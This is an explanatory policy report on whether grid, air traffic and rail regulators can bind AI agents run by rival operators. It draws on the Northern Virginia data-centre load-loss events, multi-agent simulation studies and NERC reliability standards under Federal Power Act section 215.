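# Can grid, rail and air traffic regulators set common rules for AI agents run by competing operators?

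## The operators, their AI agents and their regulators

Many firms, many of them competitors, share electricity grids, airspace and railways, and a mistake by one can cut off, delay or endanger the customers of the others. Governments appoint regulators to set the terms of use. Most of those terms date from a time when people made the decisions, or when machines made them in ways an engineer could write out in full. Firms now leave more of the decisions to software. Battery owners let programs bid into power markets, data centres are testing programs that cut their power draw when the grid is short, and airlines plan routes with AI tools. Whether regulators can hold all such software to the same rules of behaviour, whoever owns it, is an open question in law and engineering.

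Here, an *agent* is software that chooses and carries out actions for a firm with little or no human approval of each action. An *operator* is a firm, such as a generator, data centre, airline, drone company or railway, that runs an agent on a shared system. Industry usage is looser. Suppliers also use "agent" for programs that only give advice, and engineers use "system operator" for the body that balances a grid, which is separate from the firms that use the grid. Air traffic control providers and railway infrastructure managers have a similar role.

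### How firms share a grid, a sky and a track

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators must produce at every moment what customers are using. The frequency of the alternating current reflects this balance. It is normally 50 cycles a second in Europe and Australia and 60 in North America, and most large generators turn in step with it. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls across the whole interconnected grid, and it rises when supply exceeds demand. Voltage, roughly the electrical pressure at a given point, is more local, though a fault on a big line can lower it over a wide area for a fraction of a second. Generators, factories and data centres have protective devices that disconnect them when frequency or voltage strays too far from normal, and a large disconnection disturbs the grid again.

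To absorb such shocks, the system operator buys reserves, which are capacity that generators, batteries or willing customers hold back. Some reserves respond automatically within seconds, while others take minutes. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs the grid and wholesale market for most of California, also re-dispatches its system through the market every five minutes and sends plants their instructions through an automated channel, according to CAISO's *Resource Performance Expectations Refresher Training* (2026). Its staff can intervene with an "exceptional dispatch" when needed. Supply can still fall short. In February 2021, record cold in Texas drove demand to 69 gigawatts, above the 67 expected for even an extreme winter peak, as Kroposki notes in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*. Power plants also failed in the cold, and the system operator cut off millions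 of customers to stop the grid's frequency from collapsing.

Air traffic management has two stages. Before departure, traffic managers compare planned flights with the capacity of each airport and stretch of airspace, then delay or reroute some of them. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both does this and regulates the airlines. FAA's *Modern Skies* describes new software that estimates traffic flows from flight plans, airline schedules and live aircraft positions, so that managers at a national command centre can adjust schedules and trajectories. During flight, an aircraft passes through a series of airspace sectors, and a controller in each one issues instructions, known as clearances, that keep aircraft apart. Small drones mostly fly below this traffic and rely on separate digital traffic services.

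Trains cannot steer around one another and may need a kilometre or more to stop, so signalling usually allows only one train at a time into each section of line. In the EU, an infrastructure manager controls the line and allots timetable slots, or paths, to train companies that may compete on the same route. The big American freight railways mostly own the track they run on and also host other companies' trains, so the company controlling the line is not always neutral.

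An aircraft under air traffic control or a train on a signalled line needs permission before it moves. A data centre on a power grid can drop a large load instantly without permission, and the effect reaches every other user before anyone in the control room can react. Competing operators' agents therefore affect each other more directly on a grid than in the air or on the rails.

### Three kinds of agent, and what they may do unaided

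Engineers have automated all three systems for decades, and the label "AI" covers very different things. Kroposki, who directs a power systems centre at a US government laboratory, traces the grid's AI tools from the expert systems of the 1980s, which copied human experts through if-then rules, to machine learning and then, from 2017, to the foundation models behind today's chatbots. A regulator can similarly divide these tools into three kinds. *Fixed logic* follows written instructions and does not learn. A *learning system* derives its behaviour from data or from trial and error. A *language-model agent* uses a large language model, which reads and writes ordinary text, to plan a series of steps and call other programs to carry them out. An engineer can, at least in principle, predict what fixed logic will do by reading it line by line, but must rely mainly on testing for the other two.

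Real products combine these kinds. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), a slide deck on the website of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), describes a design for grid planning studies in which a language model takes a planner's request and runs the sequence of steps, while conventional simulators do the calculations.

Some systems that follow fixed rules already act without a human. Train protection equipment on many main lines brakes a train that exceeds its limits, whatever the driver does. In power markets the clearest example is the auto-bidder, which sets or changes a firm's bids. AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third party services* (2026), a bulletin from the Australian Energy Regulator (AER), defines auto-bidding as the work of an algorithm with pre-defined rules and "little or no human intervention". The extent of human involvement is disputed. *Submission to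 the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026), from the battery company Fluence, argues that a human trader's change of settings often triggers a revised bid, which the algorithm then executes and submits. On that account, people choose the strategy and software makes the individual bids. Fluence was arguing against a new disclosure duty, so it had reason to stress the human role. The AER has also asked the industry how it uses AI in bidding, so pre-defined rules may not describe auto-bidding for long.

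Learning systems have also begun to control grid equipment. State Grid Zhejiang, a Chinese grid company, is piloting a dispatch agent in Xinchang County that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves through trial, error and reward. On 12 June 2026, as solar output surged, the agent issued commands that halted hydropower units and changed the operating mode of five local lines, which ended a reverse flow of power, according to Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026). The state news agency doesn't mention human approval of these commands or describe the limits on the agent. It reports that the area's use of local renewable power rose by about 32 per cent year on year, but some or all of that rise could be due to new solar panels or better weather.

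The pilot looks unusual even for China. Grids that put reliability first mostly use AI to assist human decisions, because current legislation cannot assign responsibility for the tools' errors, Gao Hongchao said in Dialogue Earth's *How far can AI improve China's power grid?*. Gao works on a national project on virtual power plants, which are pools of small generators, batteries and flexible customers that act as one plant. State Grid Zhejiang also runs the network itself, so its agent faces no competitor.

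A trial in London came closer to the case of competing operators. Over five days in December 2025, Emerald AI's software managed 96 Nvidia processors at a data centre belonging to the cloud firm Nebius. Electrical Review's *UK-first AI grid trial cuts London data centre power demand* (2026) reports that the software cut the cluster's electricity demand by up to 40 per cent in response to simulated grid events while the computing jobs carried on. The trial used only a small fraction of the processors in a modern data centre, but the partners plan a site of nearly 100 megawatts in Virginia on the same model. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* states that regulators will receive the performance data to inform future rules on connecting such "power flexible" sites.

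Language-model agents have less direct control. The most advanced deployment on public record is at CAISO, the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States. CAISO receives more than 700 new requests a day to take generators or transmission equipment out of service, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time per outage day. Genie, a tool from the software supplier OATI, now divides that work among several language-model programs. One writes nightly reports that flag anomalies, another answers questions about procedures and cites its sources, and a third watches critical outages and raises alerts. Khuhro, an OATI executive, writes in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that Genie processes more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes a night and that human reviewers make the final decisions. His article gives no error rates. By the definition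 above, Genie is mostly an adviser. Its scope may widen, since one of the people behind it expects "hundreds of agents" eventually, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*.

Research tools are limited in much the same way. The control-room assistant in Kroposki's slides proposes a step, such as redispatching generation, and waits for a yes or no. *Grid-Mind* (2026), a paper on a language-model agent that assesses requests to connect to the grid, describes language-model agents for power system operations as being at "an early stage of development".

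In aviation, the FAA has left decisions to people but expanded its use of AI quickly. In November 2026 it extended SMART, an AI system that predicts congestion from about 200 data streams, to all 22 centres that handle en route traffic. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists analyse the system's output, the national command centre passes on their recommendations, local managers decide whether to adopt them, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The FAA says the system helped reroute 180 flights in its first weeks, saving an average of ten minutes each. More than two dozen members of Congress had asked the agency to suspend the first deployment until it answered questions about safety evaluation and training. The expansion came 50 days after launch, although the FAA had planned a 90-day evaluation.

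Airlines also see SMART's picture of the traffic, and the FAA's *SMART One Pager* presents this shared view as a way for the agency and airlines to agree on routes and departure times. At least one airline, Alaska Airlines, also has a planning tool from SMART's supplier. Its dispatchers use the tool, which the airline's Bret Peyton calls "a decision-making aid" in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026).

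Britain is testing AI agents for air traffic controllers' work. Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026) describes agents that would watch each sector and recommend clearances for a controller to judge. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the air traffic provider NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, builds such agents in simulation. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) explains that the project assesses them with the basic course that NATS gives its trainees. The agents failed their first assessment. In an article for CANSO, the trade body of air navigation providers, the project team blames a shortage of processing power rather than the agents' logic.

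In late 2026, the newest software mostly gives advice, and much of it serves the central coordinating body. Most of the software known to act for competing firms is older and rule-based. But firms have little reason to publish what their trading programs do, so the public record probably understates how much newer software acts for them.

### Who can tell an operator what to do

Sector regulators have four main instruments. A reliability or safety standard is a technical requirement that everyone in a class must meet. A licence or certificate gives permission to operate, and the regulator can tighten its conditions or revoke it. Market rules govern how firms may bid, what they must disclose and how prices are set. An order after an incident requires particular firms to fix or stop something.

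On mild, sunny days, rooftop solar can leave Australia's main grid with too little demand to run securely. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) responds by issuing notices to the market, directing batteries and, as a last resort, curtailing rooftop panels. Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage investment at stake as Australia's AEMC consults* reports on a different approach proposed to the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which writes the market's rules. The wholesale price would automatically drop to its floor of minus A$1,000 per megawatt-hour whenever AEMO declares the most severe condition. This rule would affect every bidder and its software at once, whereas a direction affects only the firms that receive it.

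The table lists the main holders of each instrument. It leaves out accident investigators such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can recommend changes but cannot order them. Market rules appear only for electricity; the closest equivalents in aviation and rail are the rules for allocating airport slots and train paths.

| | Standards | Licences and certificates | Market rules (grid) | Orders after an incident |
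|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Grid: North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts, FERC approves. Air: FAA. Rail: Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) | Grid: FERC, for sales at market prices. Air: FAA. Rail: Surface Transportation Board | FERC; in most of Texas, the state utility commission | Grid: FERC and NERC. Air: FAA. Rail: FRA |
| **European Union** | European Commission adopts. Drafts come from network companies and the regulators' agency ACER (grid), the aviation agency EASA and the railway agency ERA | Grid: national authorities. Air: EASA and national authorities. Rail: ERA and national authorities | Commission, ACER and national regulators | Grid and rail: national authorities. Air: EASA and national authorities |
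| **Great Britain** | Grid: Ofgem approves industry codes. Air: ministers and the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). Rail: ministers and the industry body RSSB | Grid: Ofgem. Air: CAA. Rail: Office of Rail and Road (ORR) | Ofgem | Grid: Ofgem. Air: CAA. Rail: ORR |
| **Australia** | Grid: AEMC and its Reliability Panel. Air: Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA). Rail: ministers, through a national safety law | Grid: AEMO registers firms. Air: CASA. Rail: Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR) | AEMC writes, AER enforces | Grid: AER, mainly through the courts. Air: CASA. Rail: ONRSR |

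### What makes a rule common

A *common rule* is a binding requirement on how the agents of different operators must behave on the system they share. Much of what regulators have published about automation so far, including the AER's bulletin, does not set rules of this kind. According to *Electricity Market Participants on Notice* (2026), a summary by the law firm K&L Gates, the AER asks firms that buy bidding services to understand how the service supports compliance, audit it regularly, keep contingency plans, and record the instructions or algorithm behind each automated rebid. Suppliers may also be liable if their service contributes to a breach.

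This is sensible advice about how one firm should manage its own operations. But even if every battery owner in the market followed it fully, their programs might still all respond to the same price in the same five minutes. A common rule would govern the response itself. It might cap how fast output may change, require a data centre to stay connected through a brief dip in voltage (*ride-through*), or determine which of two drones gives way.

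Some duties are borderline cases. The AER has floated a requirement for firms to disclose whether an auto-bidder made a given rebid. Fluence opposed this, arguing that most battery rebids mix human intention with algorithmic execution. Disclosure would not change how any agent bids, but it would show the regulator where agents interact, which one firm's private records alone cannot show.

Whether a regulator can bind agents that belong to rival operators is mainly a matter of law. The instruments in the table mostly apply to a firm, a machine or a licensed person, so a regulator has to regulate the agent through one of those. What to require of the agents is harder to settle on paper, because a page of if-then rules, a learning system and a language model must all be able to meet the requirement, and an inspector must be able to check it without trusting any of the firms that own them.

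## Showing that agents which each work properly can fail together

A common rule costs firms money and limits what their software may do, so a regulator that wants one first has to show a hazard that rules for single firms would miss. Such a hazard exists if every operator's agent could pass an inspection on its own and the shared system could still fail. That can happen because the agents all respond to one event in the same way, because they react to each other, or because together they want more of something than there is. (Bidding programs can also learn to keep prices high, but that is a question for market rules.)

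### Shared triggers, feedback and scarcity

The simplest case is a shared trigger. A dip in voltage or a change in price reaches many agents at once, and each compares it with a threshold. If the thresholds are alike, the agents all act together. Grid planners normally count on customers behaving more independently. Suppose 60 data centres each draw 50 megawatts (MW), and each has a one-in-ten chance of disconnecting during a given fault. If the chances are independent, the grid loses 300 MW on average and almost never more than 700 MW. If all 60 share one setting, the average is still 300 MW, but one fault in ten disconnects the full 3,000 MW. An inspector looking at any single site would find the same one-in-ten chance in both cases.

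German solar panels once shared a setting of this kind, at 50.2 Hz. Prices can have the same effect on electric cars, since charging programs that follow a tariff may all start when power becomes cheap. *A Multi-Agent, Laxity-Based Aggregation Strategy for Cost-Effective Electric Vehicle Charging* (2025) lists the resulting synchronised spikes in demand as a known weakness of relying on prices for coordination.

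Agents that share no setting can still fail together through feedback, in which one agent's action changes the conditions that another measures, and the second agent's reaction changes them again. When a data centre disconnects, less power flows through the lines nearby and the voltage rises, which may push a neighbour past its own upper voltage limit. If every megawatt lost leads to the loss of *g* more, an initial loss *L* grows to *L* + *gL* + *g*²*L* and so on, for a total of *L*/(1 − *g*) if *g* is below 1. At *g* = 0.5, the total is twice the initial loss. At 1 or above, the loss keeps growing until nothing is left to disconnect or someone intervenes. Feedback can also make a system swing, as when several batteries correct the same frequency error, overshoot, and all reverse. In the air, one aircraft's avoiding manoeuvre can defeat another's, as in the 2002 collision over Überlingen.

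*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes such a loop in electricity trading. An optimistic forecast of renewable output prompts several trading bots to buy. The price rises slightly, programs that follow price trends buy too, and the trade press reports the rise, which the bots treat as another reason to buy. Eventually a power plant fails or traders take their profits, and the price collapses. The first step is odd, because a forecast of plentiful renewable power would normally lower prices, but another signal could start the same loop. The loop is a hypothetical scenario that the researchers did not test. Their supporting evidence comes from other markets and includes the 2010 "flash crash" and a study of herding in energy markets when oil prices swung sharply. They also acknowledge that mature trading programs may have exit rules that stop them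 from following a trend indefinitely.

Scarcity can cause a failure even without a trigger. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "competitive resource overreach", in which each agent's request is reasonable on its own, but together the requests exceed what the system can supply, and performance collapses even though a workable division existed. Car chargers on a suburban street can overload their shared transformer while each stays within its own rating. In the set-up of *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), which gives energy from a battery as an example, agents can also fail by making too few requests, which wastes capacity, as well as too many, which overloads the system.

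### Northern Virginia, July 2024

The best evidence from a real system comes from data centres in Northern Virginia. The utility Dominion Energy supplies them, and PJM Interconnection runs the regional grid and wholesale market. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reconstructs the first large event.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent short circuit. Circuit breakers disconnected the line within a few hundredths of a second, then switched it back on. This standard practice, called automatic reclosing, works because many faults are brief, but this one persisted. The controls tried three times at each end of the line, mostly at different moments, and the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted 42 to 66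 milliseconds and cut the voltage to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

Data centres use uninterruptible power supplies to protect against voltage dips. The common battery type takes over the load at once and returns it when the grid voltage recovers, so demand on the grid drops only briefly. Another type uses a flywheel and a diesel engine, and staff typically have to switch the load back by hand. Some sites with either type also had logic that counted the dips. After a set number, typically three within one minute, the site moved to backup power and stayed there until someone reconnected it manually.

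The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand then left the grid and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres, and the utility's equipment disconnected none of it. The drop in demand raised the frequency to 60.047 Hz and the voltage to 1.07 times its nominal level. To bring the voltage back down, operators switched off capacitor banks, which raise it. NERC concluded that most of the loss came from the interaction between the line's reclosing sequence and the data centres' counters.

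The reclosing controls and the counters both did what their owners wanted. Shalin Savalia, who designs data centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, wrote in a personal capacity in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that "no individual setting was wrong". But in Savalia's view, nobody had coordinated the two protection schemes, and the industry had copied its designs from campus to campus. A data centre's own log would record the evening as a success because the servers kept running.

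### Northern Virginia, July 2026

A similar loss of about 1,500 MW occurred in February 2025, and a much larger one followed on 22 July 2026. According to Dominion's preliminary findings, published with Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), a conductor on a 230-kilovolt line pulled loose from its fitting at 7:56 a.m., apparently because badly tightened bolts had let it overheat. The breakers cleared the fault in two to three cycles, or up to 50 milliseconds, and again tried to reclose. By Dominion's timeline, the line tripped at 7:56:09, reclosed and tripped again almost at once, and two more attempts to reclose failed at 7:56:25 and 7:56:30. Three seconds after the last attempt, the grid had lost 2,970 MW of data centre demand.

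That timing would fit counters set to three dips a minute, but the preliminary findings don't mention counters. PJM attributes the loss only to the data centres' likely failure to ride through the disturbance.

The lost demand then raised the voltage, and a further 1,099 MW of data centres switched to backup power in response, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*. This second wave was 37 per cent the size of the first. If every later wave had kept that ratio, the formula above would give a total of about 4,700 MW. The waves stopped there, as automatic equipment and operators brought the voltage down.

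Early reports put the loss at about 3,000 MW. PJM and Dominion later put it at roughly 3,800 MW (the two waves add up to slightly more), which made it the largest event of its kind in PJM's history. It removed nearly 4 per cent of PJM's demand and 22 per cent of the demand in Dominion's zone. There was no blackout, and PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes (NERC's standard allows 30). Customers returned to the grid within half an hour.

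PJM and Savalia describe the problem differently. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, told members that the data centres "are too sensitive" and disconnect too early. If that is the whole problem, a regulator need only set a minimum tolerance for every site. If Savalia is right about coordination, the rule must also account for what the utility's breakers do. Dominion's requirement now does so. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) reports that large customers must ride through at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each. That is close to the 2024 sequence.

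No NERC reliability standard applied to data centres at the time, so these agents worked properly if they met their owners' requirements. They left the grid when they should have stayed, but an audit of each firm against its own aims would have found little to correct.

Regulators acted on documented near misses without waiting for a blackout. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) dates from 16 July, six days before the 3,800 MW loss. It cites several disturbances recorded by NERC that computational loads (data centres and crypto mines) had caused or worsened.

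### What the frequency figures imply

The 2024 figures give a rough measure of how much a sudden loss of demand raises the frequency of the whole Eastern Interconnection, the connected grid that covers most of eastern North America. If the frequency was exactly 60 Hz beforehand, a loss of 1,500 MW raised it by 0.047 Hz, or 0.1 Hz for about every 3,190 MW. At that rate, a loss of 3,000 MW should raise it by 0.094 Hz, to 60.094 Hz.

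PJM measured a peak of 60.092 Hz on 22 July 2026. The predicted peak looks almost identical if the loss was "roughly 3,000 MW", the figure Henry gave for the regional reliability body in Texas that August in *Large Load Risk*. But for the full 3,800 MW, the same ratio gives a predicted peak of 60.119 Hz, well above the measured one.

| | Demand lost | Frequency rise | MW per 0.1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
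| July 2024 | 1,500 MW | 0.047 Hz | 3,190 |
| July 2026, first wave only | 2,970 MW | 0.092 Hz | 3,230 |
| July 2026, whole loss | 3,800 MW | 0.092 Hz | 4,130 |

The correct 2026 row depends on when demand dropped, which is disputed. Dominion's timeline puts the second wave 67 seconds after the first. Power plants would already have been reducing output by then, so the peak would reflect only the first wave, and the simple ratio would hold. PJM's demand data show almost the entire drop by 7:56:45, which would mean that frequency changed less per megawatt than in 2024. This is also plausible, because many generators' automatic controls don't respond to deviations of less than a few hundredths of a hertz, so each extra megawatt of a larger disturbance changes frequency less. The ratio also depends on the starting frequency, and falls to about 2,630 MW if that was 59.99 Hz in 2024. A fair range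 is therefore 2,600 to 4,100 MW per 0.1 Hz.

PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of large computational load, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability as Data Center* (2026). If all of that load disconnected at once, the frequency would rise by roughly 0.25 to 0.4 Hz on these figures. PJM's proposed rules would have data centres keep drawing their normal power up to 61.2 Hz, so the rise would use at most a third of the margin above the grid's normal 60 Hz.

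Voltage has much less margin than frequency. Under the same proposal, data centres should return to near-normal consumption once the voltage is between 0.9 and 1.1 times nominal. In 2024, voltage peaked at 1.07 times nominal, 70 per cent of the way to the upper limit, while frequency moved 4 per cent of the way to its limit. High voltage also set off the second wave in 2026. A regulator that judged the hazard by frequency alone would underestimate it and would probably miss the feedback.

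### What fixed logic can show about learning agents

The Virginia events involved fixed logic. The 2024 counters followed a written instruction, and nothing in the findings on either event points to a learning system or a language model. The events show that similar settings and a common signal are enough to cause a gigawatt-scale failure, even when the systems aren't intelligent and the firms have no contact. Learning agents could also have similar settings and a common signal, for example if rival firms bought the same product or trained their own agents on the same price history.

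The events do not show that learning agents would behave alike. A learning agent might learn that it does better by waiting while the others move, which would spread the response out, or it might settle on a threshold that nobody chose. The time scales also differ, since backup power systems act within milliseconds, while the newer software mostly adjusts schedules, bids and computing loads over seconds to hours. If the kind of program that Emerald AI tried in London ran at dozens of large sites, the more likely danger would be many sites cutting or restoring demand in response to the same grid signal, which a trial at one site cannot test.

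Investigators in 2024 also had the advantage that data centre owners could explain the counting rule once NERC asked. With a learning system, they might not get such an explanation.

### Experiments with learning and language-model agents

Researchers have begun to put several such agents on one shared resource, so far in simulation. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) comes closest to a power grid. Four language-model agents each play a "prosumer", a customer that both produces and uses electricity, with a surplus by day and a need at night. They draw on a common energy reserve in conditions ranging from abundance to scarcity. Each agent's goal is to keep its own supply going, and it is not told to preserve the reserve. The agents overdrew the reserve even when conditions allowed them to sustain it, which defeated their own longer-term aim.

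Operators might be able to fix this by adding a line to their agents' instructions telling them to hold back. But a firm that did so would gain little unless its rivals did the same, which is an argument for making the line compulsory.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) gives regulators a reason for caution about encouraging firms to use different software, a response the Virginia events might suggest. Seven small language models from three families repeatedly decided whether to try to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them. They did not know its capacity or how many rivals they had. Mixing different models and letting them learn from rewards both made overload more common when the resource was scarce, but the same two changes cut overload to almost nothing when it was plentiful. The agents also formed "tribes", which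 reduced overload when the resource was scarce and slightly increased it when it was plentiful.

Whether diversity among agents helps seems to depend on what causes the failure. Different thresholds should help when agents react to a shared trigger, because fewer of them act at once. But when agents compete for too little capacity, they can still make too many requests even if their software differs. Diversity also has mixed effects in Darius and colleagues' trading scenario, where agents that bet against the trend calm the market but agents that fake a trend to exploit the others destabilise it.

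Agents can still fail together when they have better information. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had language-model agents send jobs to two simulated servers, each with a limit on the jobs it could accept per round. Agents had to resubmit rejected jobs before a deadline. After a server's capacity changed, telling the agents that it might have recovered reduced the number of missed deadlines. But with all five models tested, the groups still left capacity unused after sharing their evidence. The task is computing rather than power or transport, but the lesson also applies to regulators in those sectors. Publishing live data on spare capacity won't be enough unless the agents also have some way to divide it.

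The closest transport research concerns cars choosing routes through a city. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, simulated human drivers who each sought the fastest route, then replaced a third of them with vehicles that used deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. The effect on the remaining drivers varied greatly depending on what the researchers rewarded the vehicles for. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, by an overlapping team (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025), warns that vehicles which all learn their routes at the same time may destabilise traffic and lengthen human drivers' journeys. The influence of rewards is awkward for regulators because the firm that trains an agent normally chooses its reward privately.

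These results are a weak basis for predicting what would happen on a real network. Johnson's largest model has 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and a more capable agent might cooperate better or compete harder. The published set-ups also lack many of the constraints on a real operator, such as contracts, penalties and a control room that can step in. In the traffic studies, Psarou and colleagues point out that nobody has an accurate model of how people choose routes, so vehicles trained in simulation may meet drivers who behave differently. Training the vehicles on real streets instead could cause the disruption that the research is meant to prevent, and drivers would keep adapting as the vehicles learned. *RouteRL* (2025), a paper on a simulator for this research, acknowledges that nobody yet knows which routing strategies commercial vehicles will use.

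Simulators can also make a system look safer than it is. Ting, which sells electrical sensors and so has an interest in the point, notes that a grid model will understate a possible loss if it assumes that data centres stay connected when they would really switch to backup power. Grid operators did not expect the loss of 1,500 MW in 2024, and NERC learned of the counters by asking data centre owners afterwards. A simulation of Northern Virginia built the month before the event would probably have left the counters out.

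## Finding the legal power over agents on the electricity grid

A regulator that has shown a hazard still needs a law that lets it act. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act is that law for the American grid. Congress added it in 2005, two years after a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The section made the industry's voluntary reliability standards compulsory. It contains nothing about AI agents, so a regulator has to work with its general terms.

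### Section 215, clause by clause

Subsection (b) of the U.S. Code's *Electric reliability* (2014) gives FERC jurisdiction over "all users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system", who must all comply with the standards. These are firms and public bodies, so an agent comes under the section only through whoever runs it. The section makes no exception for decisions made by software. Subsection (b) also covers government-owned and cooperative utilities, which FERC otherwise regulates very little, and Texas, where FERC has little say over the market. Alaska and Hawaii are exempt.

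The *bulk power system* consists of the "facilities and control systems" needed to run an interconnected transmission network, and the electricity from generators that the network needs to stay reliable. It excludes facilities used in local distribution. Because the definition includes control systems, software that opens and closes breakers on a high-voltage line is arguably part of the bulk power system.

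Congress defined "reliable operation" as running the system within its thermal, voltage and stability limits, so that a sudden disturbance or unexpected equipment failure does not cause "instability, uncontrolled separation, or cascading failures". A rule on how agents respond to a voltage dip fits this definition easily, but a rule against bidding programs that keep prices high falls outside it and would have to be based on market law. FERC does not have to wait for a blackout before acting, because the definition concerns failures that good operation should prevent.

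A "reliability standard" is a FERC-approved requirement that provides for reliable operation. It can cover how existing facilities run and how firms design new ones, but it cannot require anyone to enlarge facilities or build new lines or power plants. NERC could therefore require a battery's software to keep it connected through a dip, but could not make a utility build a second line to reduce the number of customers affected. Subsection (i) also bars NERC and FERC from enforcing standards for safety or for adequacy, which roughly means having enough supply. States may regulate both, as well as reliability, as long as they do not contradict a federal standard.

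FERC cannot write standards itself. NERC drafts and files each one, and FERC either approves it or sends it back. But FERC can order NERC to submit a standard on "a specific matter", and FERC's regulations let it set a deadline. This leaves the drafting to people with technical knowledge of the grid. It also helps with Canada, whose grid connects to the American one, because NERC is not a US government agency and can seek recognition there.

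FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but it may not defer to NERC on how a standard affects competition. That exception could matter for rules on rival firms' agents, because operators help draft the standards. Some would gain from a requirement that their own software already met and a competitor's did not.

### Standards that already constrain an agent

In practice, NERC enforces its standards against the firms on its register. When FERC approved the first 83 standards in 2007, it required each one to identify which users, owners and operators it covered. A firm therefore needs to know whether it must register and which standards apply to its class.

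FERC groups the standards into categories such as operations, protection and control, emergency preparedness and cybersecurity. AI has no category of its own, but several standards restrict what any controller may do, whether it uses fixed logic or learns.

The clearest examples are NERC's standards on frequency and voltage. PRC-024-4 limits the protection settings that can disconnect conventional generators, and PRC-029-1 requires solar farms, wind farms and grid batteries to ride through disturbances. Both take effect on 1 October 2026, according to the *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards. If a battery owner's bidding program disconnected the battery during a disturbance that PRC-029-1 covers, the owner could be in breach, even if disconnecting was profitable.

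These standards are also a precedent for rules about collective behaviour. FERC ordered the work behind PRC-029-1 because inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, were tripping or briefly stopping "in aggregate". The grid could have tolerated losing one solar farm, but many were reacting to the same fault.

A second group of standards concerns instructions. Under TOP-001, a registered firm must follow a transmission operator's operating instruction unless doing so is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. If a generator uses an agent, the control room's instructions must therefore override the agent's decisions. But NERC's glossary defines an operating instruction as a command from operating personnel. If a control room let an agent issue commands on its own, the firms that received them might have no duty under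 TOP-001 to obey, though market rules or contracts might still require it.

A third standard, PER-003, requires the organisations that run the grid in real time to staff their control desks with people who hold a NERC certificate, so a company can't replace its control room staff with an agent. But the standard doesn't specify how many decisions the certified person must make, so an agent could probably do most of the switching while that person watched.

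NERC already has a procedure for reviewing some automatic switching. A *remedial action scheme* detects "predetermined" conditions on the grid and then trips generators, disconnects customers or reconfigures lines. Under PRC-012, the owner must submit a new scheme to the reliability coordinator for review before putting it into service. This works well for fixed logic, but it is less clear whether a learning agent falls within the definition, because the conditions that make it act may not have been determined in advance.

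### Is a data centre a "user"?

For most of NERC's history, none of this applied to electricity customers. National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026) explains that the standards traditionally treated demand as something grid companies had to forecast and plan for. In May 2026 this limited what NERC could do about computational loads. NERC's *Level 3 Alert Essential Actions to Industry* (2026) sets out its plan for a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, covering data centres' modelling, commissioning, protection and control. But data centres weren't on the register, so NERC had to address the alert to grid companies, which had until 3 August to reply. An alert is also weaker than a standard, because recipients must report what they have done about it but NERC cannot penalise them for declining to take the actions.

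NERC had by then decided to regulate the data centres directly. In March it told FERC that it would file its first standards for large loads by the end of the year. FERC's order of 16 July made that plan an obligation, because the commissioners wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". Under section 215(d), FERC ordered NERC to file one or more standards by 31 December 2026. Under section 215(f), which covers NERC's internal rules, it told NERC to develop criteria for registering computational loads. NERC must also submit a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. The order placed no immediate duties on data centres, according to the law firm Willkie's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026).

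NERC's first proposal, in April, would have required registration for sites of 20 MW or more that were connected at 60 kilovolts (kV) or more and had over 1 MW of computing equipment, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). These figures resembled a threshold that NERC had recently adopted for generators. After industry comments, NERC (2026) published a revised proposal in August with two classes, Computational Load Owner and Computational Load Operator. It raised the size threshold to 50 MW and the voltage threshold to 100 kV.

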